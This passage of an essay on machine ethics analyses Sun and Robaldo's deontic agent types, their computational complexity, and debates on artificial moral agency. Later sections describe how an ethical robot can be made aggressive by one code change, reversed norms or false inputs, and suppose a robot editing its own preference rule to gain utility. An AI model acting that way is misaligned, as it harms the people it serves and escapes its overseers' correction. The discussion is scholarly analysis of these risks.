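The choice of logic matters more here than the choice among the agent types that put duty first. If the agent controls only whether it drinks and whether it drives, out1 makes both mandatory, so the social agent, the moral agent and both impartial agents all drive drunk.

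Defeasible deontic logic uses only simple statements and their negations. Roughly, a duty holds if some applicable rule supports it and stronger applicable rules override all those against it. This makes the logic much faster to compute.

### Measuring the difficulty

A robot can use a logic only if it can finish the calculation in time. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, in the worst case. These are the classes that matter here:

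- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Fast" below means in P.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check fast. To show that a formula can be true, for instance, it is enough to give one assignment of truth values that makes it true. Finding that assignment may take far longer, because the number of assignments doubles with every variable.
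- coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such evidence. One situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.
- Π₂ᵖ is like coNP, except that checking the evidence may require an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in a single step. Σ₂ᵖ is the corresponding class for "yes".
- Δ₃ᵖ contains the problems that are fast for a computer with an oracle for Σ₂ᵖ.

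A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. All known methods for solving the complete problems of the classes above, except those of P, become very slow on some large inputs.

### The cost of finding a duty

The simplest question is whether *x* is obligatory when the agent doesn't need to resolve any conflicts. Under out1, there is short evidence for a "no" answer. For each norm that doesn't apply, it includes a situation in which the facts hold but the norm's condition doesn't. It also includes one situation in which the agent fulfils all the obligations from the remaining norms but *x* is false.

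In the 2017 paper, Sun and Robaldo show that this question is coNP-complete for out1, out2 and out4. For out3, they show only that it is coNP-hard and can be solved in polynomial time with an NP oracle. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) proves that the question is coNP-complete for all four logics. It also translates each question into a single propositional formula of manageable length, so an agent can use existing programs that test whether a formula can be true. By this measure, reasoning by cases and chaining add no difficulty, since ordinary propositional reasoning is also coNP-complete.

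Resolving conflicts is harder. To show that *x* is not a duty, one must find a maximal consistent subset of the norms that doesn't yield *x*. Verifying that the subset is consistent and maximal requires further consistency checks. Even 20 norms have more than a million subsets.

Sun and Robaldo prove that the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete for cautious agents and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for bold ones, under all four logics. This conflict-resolving logic also has no known proof theory, according to *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), so an agent can't simply justify its verdict with a chain of derivation rules, as it can for plain output.

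Ranking the norms doesn't make the problem harder in this sense. Sun's thesis proves that prioritised out1 is also Π₂ᵖ-complete, and *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) gives the same result for two earlier ranked logics, one by Brewka and one by Baader and Hollunder. The main results are:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is *x* in the plain output? | coNP-complete |
| Is *x* a duty after cautious conflict resolution, without ranks? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
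| Is *x* a duty under prioritised out1? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is *x* a duty in Hansen's logic? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a strategy mandatory, positively permitted or prohibited? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a strategy negatively permitted? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the agent prefer one outcome to another? | in Δ₃ᵖ |

Sun finds these levels of complexity tolerable because modal logic is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains all the classes above. But the comparison favors input/output logic, because the PSPACE result covers formulas with modal operators inside other modal operators, which input/output logic doesn't have. Sun's thesis also cites a result that, without such nesting, testing whether a formula can be true is only NP-complete for the modal logics K and T, which is easier than resolving conflicts between norms.

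Sun and colleagues place Horty's logic higher still, at least as hard as every problem in Δ₃ᵖ. Their proof seems to have a gap. It starts from the problem of deciding whether the last variable is true in a particular assignment of truth values. Of the assignments that pass a certain test, this is the one that makes the earliest variables true wherever possible. Sun and colleagues claim that the last variable is true in this assignment exactly when that variable is a duty.

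But the norms in the proof have no ranking, so nothing favours "true" over "false". Suppose there is one variable, *p*, and every assignment passes the test. The assignment picked makes *p* true, but one self-supporting set of norms requires *p* and another requires ¬*p*, so *p* is not a duty. This argument therefore doesn't show that Horty's logic is harder than Hansen's. Horty's is still at least as hard, because the hardness proof for Hansen's logic also works for it.

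### Whether every type costs the same

The 2015 paper states that deciding whether a strategy is mandatory is Π₂ᵖ-complete for every type. This holds for all four logics that the types use, although the thesis proves it only for prioritised out1.

The problem is at least this hard under each of them. If all the norms have the same rank, every maximal subset is among the best, so prioritised output is the same as cautious output without ranks. The 2017 paper proves that this case is Π₂ᵖ-hard for out1 to out4.

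The problem is also no harder than this. Sun's proof for out1 gives a quick method, using an NP oracle, to check whether a maximal subset is among the best. The method takes each norm in turn, joins it to the members of the subset that rank at least as high, and tests whether the result is consistent and better than the subset. The test relies only on the fact that removing norms never adds anything to the plain output. This holds for all four logics, so the same method works for each.

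However, some types of agent need more computation than others to choose an action. Sun's bound for comparing two outcomes allows the agent to check all four grades for both strategies, which makes eight hard checks. An amoral agent needs none of them because it only calculates utilities, which is fast. A selfish agent needs the grades only when utilities tie, and a negatively impartial agent checks only whether each strategy is prohibited. A social robot that chose by utility whenever it ran out of time would therefore act amorally just when its duties were hardest to work out.

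Comparing two outcomes is also only part of choosing. An agent that controls 20 variables can have more than a million strategies, unless its designer gives it a shorter list.

### A fast method for simple norms

Sun solves this by restricting the language. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *speak* or ¬*speak*. Facts and norms' conditions may contain only literals joined by "and", and each norm's obligation must be a single literal. Under prioritised out1, a literal is then obligatory exactly when some applicable norm for it outranks every applicable norm for its opposite.

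Suppose the care robot has these norms, from highest to lowest rank:

- (*fallen*, *speak*): if the patient has fallen, speak to the patient.
- (*night* ∧ *shared*, ¬*speak*): at night in a shared room, don't speak.
- (*fallen*, *call*): if the patient has fallen, call the nurse.

The patient falls at night in a shared room, so all three norms apply. The norm for speaking outranks the norm against it, so the robot ought to speak. No norm opposes calling the nurse, so it ought to call as well. If the robot controls only these two variables, doing both is mandatory. The robot only has to compare norms in pairs, not search through subsets of them, and doubling the number of norms roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

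Reasoning by cases remains hard even if every formula is a conjunction of literals. Sun and Robaldo were too optimistic when they conjectured in 2015 that this restriction would make all their problems tractable. Suppose a robot has no relevant facts and many norms that require it to stay, each with a different combination of conditions. Under out2, it ought to stay exactly when these combinations together cover every possible situation, and deciding whether they do is coNP-complete. The same argument applies to out4.

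Chaining can also be hard to compute if norms share a rank. Twenty pairs of equally ranked opposites, such as (⊤, *p*) and (⊤, ¬*p*), produce more than a million maximal subsets, and other norms can make a duty depend on all of those subsets. If no two norms share a rank, the agent can go through them in order of rank and keep each one that is consistent with those already kept, so out3 becomes fast for norms of this simple form.

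### What the simple norms can't express

The restriction excludes several norms and facts from earlier examples:

- The fact that Ann or Ben is coming, without saying which.
- The duty that at least one of two robots call the fire brigade.
- The hospital's ban on taking the corridor and going fast. Rewriting it as "if you take the corridor, don't go fast" doesn't help, because the robot is still choosing its route and out1 applies the norm only once the route is a fact.
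- The cottage rule "no fence and no dog" as a single norm. The designer has to split it in two, which can change the owner's duties.

The party norms fit the restricted language, so the agent quickly concludes that it ought to drink and drive. The usual fix is to reword your mother's instruction as an unconditional ban on doing both, but the restricted language doesn't allow such a ban.

Sun concedes that the restriction seems too severe, and offers a version with Horn formulas that is still fast and can also express facts such as "if the patient is awake and in pain, the patient needs attention". But every clause in Sun's version must contain exactly one variable without a negation, so the designer can't state directly that the patient is not alone and would need a separate variable for "accompanied". Obligations must still be single literals, so bans on combinations remain impossible.

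Sun and colleagues propose a fast version of Hansen's logic for access control, where norms determine who may use which files. It requires a strict ranking and norms whose conditions and obligations contain no negations. Taken literally, the ban on negations removes every conflict between norms, because making all the variables true satisfies all the facts and norms at once, so the ranking has no effect. The fast version also can't handle their own example, a policy that grants access unless somebody withholds approval, because that policy needs the obligation "no access".

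This is easy to fix by allowing obligations to be negated variables. The if-then statements are still Horn clauses, so a computer can test their consistency quickly. The party puzzle can then be expressed, and the agent quickly reaches Hansen's verdict that you ought to drive. The agent still doesn't reason by cases, so the robot with the broken camera would leave its patient, but the designer can do that reasoning in advance and add an unconditional norm to stay.

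Sun also suggests replacing input/output logic with defeasible deontic logic, which would make all these decisions efficient. But defeasible deontic logic also works with literals, so a designer would have to find another way to express a ban on a combination of actions.

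## Whether a programmed type is, and remains, an ethical character

An agent that puts its duties first can only be as good as its norms. Suppose a hospital's reception robot has one norm, (*unpaid*, ¬*admit*), which forbids it to admit anybody who can't pay. The robot controls only whether it admits people, and it gets a utility of 1 for each patient it admits. Somebody without money arrives having a stroke. Four of Sun's six types, including the social and moral robots, turn the patient away. The amoral and selfish robots, which are at the bottom of Sun's scale, rightly admit the patient.

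### Obedience to bad norms

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him anyway, and most readers think better of Huck for it. Sun's types rank agents by how far they obey whatever norms they have, so "obedient" would be a better name than "moral" for the highest type.

Sun deliberately separates norms from character, however, which makes this kind of fault easy to find. An inspector can see that the reception robot's type is fine but one of its norms is wicked. If the hospital deletes that norm or ranks (*emergency*, *admit*) above it, the four dutiful types will admit the patient. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) makes a similar division. It verifies that a robot chooses actions that keep people from harm when it can, but takes the robot's ethical priorities as given.

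This answer leaves the problem with whoever approves the norms. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, consider three standards for judging a machine's conduct, and each has a weakness. Public opinion differs between cultures and can be badly wrong, as it was about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most of everyday morality; for example, it allows most lies.

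Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, writing in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), derive principles from examples where ethicists agree on the correct action, and would not let machines act autonomously in domains where people disagree about what the machine should do. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that not acting is also a moral choice, and that keeping self-driving cars off the road would give up the chance to prevent many accidents. The Andersons' restriction works best where a person can take over in time, whereas a reception robot that waited for agreement about unpaid care would leave the stroke patient at the desk.

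### Duties without moral sensitivity

Even with good norms, a robot may lack something we expect of a good person. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons, though it doesn't have to be conscious. It must notice what matters ethically in a situation, treat that as a moral reason, and let the reason control what it does. A fully responsible agent must also understand why an action is right or wrong.

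A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around obstacles avoids people's feet, but it doesn't distinguish them from chair legs. MedEthEx, an adviser for medical dilemmas, does better by weighing the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good, but somebody has to enter how strongly each duty applies. Semler points out that it couldn't gather this information itself in a hospital room.

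Sun's agents have the same limitation. A care robot with a duty to call the nurse if the patient has fallen needs some other source for the fact that the patient has fallen. If the patient is sitting upright and crying, and no norm covers crying, the robot cannot work out that this matters. A designer could use a language model to detect such things and pass them to the logic as facts, but the robot would still need a norm for them.

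Semler's second requirement, treating something as a moral reason, excludes a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. Semler thinks ChatGPT resembles this man, because its training rewarded answers that human raters preferred. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, it would have learned to give those. Sun's care robot comes a little closer to meeting the requirement, because it derives its duty to call the nurse from the patient's fall, which is what makes calling right. But if the designer had written (*fallen*, ¬*call*), the robot would have derived a duty not to call just as easily.

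Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding. On this account, someone who understands why an action is right can explain why, and can reach the right conclusion in a similar case. The care robot can give an explanation of sorts by citing the fall and the norm. But it can't conclude that it should call the nurse for a patient who has slumped in a chair unless the designer has written a norm for that too.

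In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Graff argues that AI systems can't have the required sensitivity even in principle. As Semler summarises the argument, machines don't share our practical experience, so in new situations they may miss what matters or weigh it strangely. Semler claims only that existing systems lack the sensitivity. Some of Semler's evidence concerns reasoning errors in language models up to OpenAI's o1. Newer models reason much better, but the argument about moral reasons doesn't depend on those errors.

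The best reply to Semler and Graff is that the aim is reliable conduct. A robot that calls a nurse for a patient on the floor gets the patient help, whether or not it understands why the patient needs it. Moor made a similar point about chess programs, which play well without consciousness. Misselhorn holds that some artificial systems are moral agents in a basic sense, but agrees with Moor that they are not full ethical agents.

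### When reliable conduct isn't enough

Semler thinks reliability is sometimes not enough, and gives the example of Camilla, an executive who has to dismiss one of two employees. Company rules let her delegate the choice, so she could ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. Semler assumes the system would choose as well as the assistant and give good reasons, but still thinks using it would be wrong.

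Suppose Fabiana loses her job and thinks the decision was a mistake. If the human assistant made it, he may have wronged her, and she can demand an apology or compensation. An AI system that isn't a moral agent can harm her but can't wrong her, just as the wind can knock somebody over without wronging them. She could complain that Camilla used the system, but Semler thinks this complaint is about the wrong thing, because her grievance is that she lost her job.

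This argument seems weaker when a system uses explicit norms. If Camilla adopts the norm "dismiss whoever joined last" and a program applies it, Fabiana can object to the norm itself, and Camilla is responsible for it, as she would be for a written company policy. The argument is more convincing when nobody chose the grounds for the decision.

Semler also limits the conclusion to decisions with high moral stakes, so people may still let an AI calendar schedule their meetings. But the stakes are also high when a patient falls, and it would be hard to defend a rule against letting a robot call the nurse. How much judgement a decision needs seems to matter more than its stakes, since calling a nurse takes almost no judgement and choosing whom to dismiss takes a lot.

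### A helper that becomes an opponent

If the aim is reliable conduct, that conduct has to last. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* how easily a programmer can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. They used two 60 cm tall humanoid Nao robots, one standing in for a person and the other acting as its assistant. The arena had two marked spots that served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. Only the assistant knew which was which.

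About once a second, the assistant compared five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action it did the following:

1. It inferred from the person's direction of movement which button they were heading for.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the person would go wherever it pointed.
3. It scored each robot's final position by its distance *d* from the incorrect button, using the formula *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))). The score is about 0.08 at the incorrect button and almost 1 far away from it.
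4. It combined the two scores into one value for the action.

The assistant then took the action with the highest value, provided that the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code for the fourth step:

| Version | Value of an action | If the person heads for the incorrect button | If the person heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
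| Ethical | the person's score | points to the correct one | doesn't interfere |
| Competitive | its own score | goes to the correct one itself | goes to the correct one itself |
| Aggressive | minus the person's score | does nothing | points to the incorrect one |

The aggressive robot gains nothing from making the person lose. It can make them lose because it predicts their movements and expects them to trust its advice. The ethical robot uses the same abilities to help. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots also makes it easier to build unethical ones.

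That conclusion applies less to Sun's agents. A social robot needs only its norms, its goals and the facts, so it may hold little information about people that somebody could use against them. But its type is just as easy to change, because swapping the order in which it compares status and utility makes it selfish.

An attacker could also leave the type alone and reverse the norms. A social robot with a duty to point to the incorrect button would behave like the aggressive robot, and an inspector who checked only its type would find nothing wrong. False information can have a similar effect. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warns that people can induce AI systems to behave badly, accidentally or deliberately. If the patient has fallen but somebody tells the care robot otherwise, it won't call the nurse, even though its type and norms are unchanged.

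*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that a truly ethical machine won't reprogram itself to get around ethics, because doing so is unethical. It still recommends safeguards against malfunction. The argument doesn't cover changes that people make to the machine, and Sun's types don't necessarily resist change. Suppose a robot could gain utility by editing its own preference rule. If no norm forbids the edit, a social robot may treat it as another permitted way to raise its utility. A norm against editing would stop the negatively impartial, social and moral robots. It might not stop the positively impartial one, which ignores prohibitions when none of its options is positively permitted.

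Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop determined designers or hackers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation. A setting that nobody could change wouldn't be a good solution either, since the hospital with the wicked admission rule must be able to correct its robot.

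### Who should hold the setting

Somebody therefore has to control the setting. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore giving this control to the passengers of self-driving cars. The knob has three positions, altruistic, impartial and egoistic, and it matters when a crash is unavoidable and the car has to either stay on course or swerve:

| Who would die | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
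|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | spares the several | spares the several | spares the several |
| One pedestrian or the passenger | spares the pedestrian | uses a preset rule or chance | spares the passenger |
| Several pedestrians or the passenger | spares the pedestrians | spares the pedestrians | spares the passenger |

These are not Sun's types, because the knob weighs the passenger's life against other people's, not norms against goals.

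A continuous version accounts for probability. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and another person's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by that person's risk of death and chooses the option with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.28, so the car stays on course. With equal weights, it would swerve.

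High settings lead to terrible choices. At *x* = 0.99, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 2% risk of death, because 0.99 × 0.02 is more than 0.01 × 1. Contissa and colleagues think that the law should limit how strongly a setting can favor the passenger, and that a manufacturer whose knob allows illegal choices should share the liability.

Their case for giving passengers the choice is partly legal. The defence of necessity may excuse a driver who saves their own life by sacrificing someone else's. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance for strangers has a weaker claim to that defence. The knob leaves the choice to the passenger whose life is at stake, though they might still have to pay compensation and a higher insurance premium.

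The other argument is that if the law required an impartial setting, people might refuse to use self-driving cars even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys from 2015 in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to oppose a law requiring cars to minimise deaths.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defend a mandatory setting because individual choice leads to results nobody wants. The earlier cooperation game, in which social agents cooperate and amoral ones defect, shows how this can happen. If owners choose their agents' types to maximise their own utility, each does better by choosing "amoral" whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and get 1. A rule that made all agents social would give both 2. Owners would have less reason to choose amoral agents if agents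 could recognise one another's types and, like Lorini's sensitive agents, defected against defectors.

A mandatory setting would still have to specify what "impartial" means. Suppose staying on course has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A utilitarian car stays on course, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 instead of 1.8. A car that follows a rule inspired by Rawls swerves, because that lowers the highest risk to any one person from 90% to 60%. Contissa and colleagues find the Rawlsian result counterintuitive. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would face a 45% risk of death if the car swerves and a 22.5% risk if it doesn't.

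The law should probably set the limits and require manufacturers to build them in, and users should choose within them only where their own safety is at stake. Contissa and colleagues already give the passenger no choice when the passenger isn't in danger. By the same reasoning, a hospital isn't entitled to a selfish setting for its delivery robots, because a robot that speeds down a corridor saves the hospital time while putting patients at risk.

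### What researchers have tested

How reliably an ethical machine behaves is an empirical question that much of the research hasn't tried to answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues examined 49 papers describing 48 machines. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest tested the machine against the judgement of experts or laypeople, or against laws, and the other half used formal proofs. They found no benchmarks for checking whether a system works as it should. Researchers rarely published their code, and about three in four machines needed input prepared by hand.

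Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) also calls objective validation an unresolved problem, and suggests developing ethics for particular domains as an intermediate step. This would make testing easier, since experts in one field can agree on typical cases more readily than philosophers can on a general theory.

A newer survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, covers a representative selection of work rather than all of it. Nearly half of the papers it examined on top-down systems, which apply principles that a designer supplies, had no evaluation, while most papers on systems that learn from data had one. This is partly because a learning system usually comes with a set of human judgements to compare it with.

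The two surveys don't show whether evaluation has improved, because Tolmeijer and colleagues record a discussion of example scenarios as an informal evaluation, while Zhong and colleagues don't count it. By Zhong and colleagues' stricter standard, the work by Hooker and Kim and by Bench-Capon has no evaluation. The field still has no standard measure, but Zhong and colleagues describe several new tools. One is Ethical Smart Grid, a simulator where researchers can compare how fairly learning agents share energy. Another generates test cases for ethical decisions and analyses the results.

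Neither Tolmeijer and colleagues' classification of machines nor Zhong and colleagues' table of evaluated work includes Sun and Robaldo's agents. These omissions are little evidence about the agents' quality, since the first survey excluded theses and the second concentrates on single agents. But Sun's thesis supports the six types only with definitions, proofs and small examples, and doesn't compare all six in a working system.

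Vanderelst and Winfield's arena would suit such a comparison, because it keeps the robot and the task the same and changes only how the robot values outcomes. Suppose the assistant gets a utility of 1 for pressing the correct button itself, and can't press and point at the same time. It has two norms: if the person heads for the incorrect button, point to the correct one, and never press a button yourself. There are no explicit permissions. Under prioritised out1, Sun's definitions predict the following:

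| Type | If the person heads for the incorrect button | If the person heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral, selfish | presses the correct one itself | presses the correct one itself |
| Positively impartial | points to the correct one | presses the correct one itself |
| Negatively impartial, social, moral | points to the correct one | leaves the button to the person |

The positively impartial robot helps a person who is about to lose but competes with one who is about to win, because in the second case none of its options is positively permitted. An experiment could also measure the robot's errors in inferring, from a person's movements, which button they are heading for. The definitions leave out these errors, which can make even a social robot apply the wrong norm.
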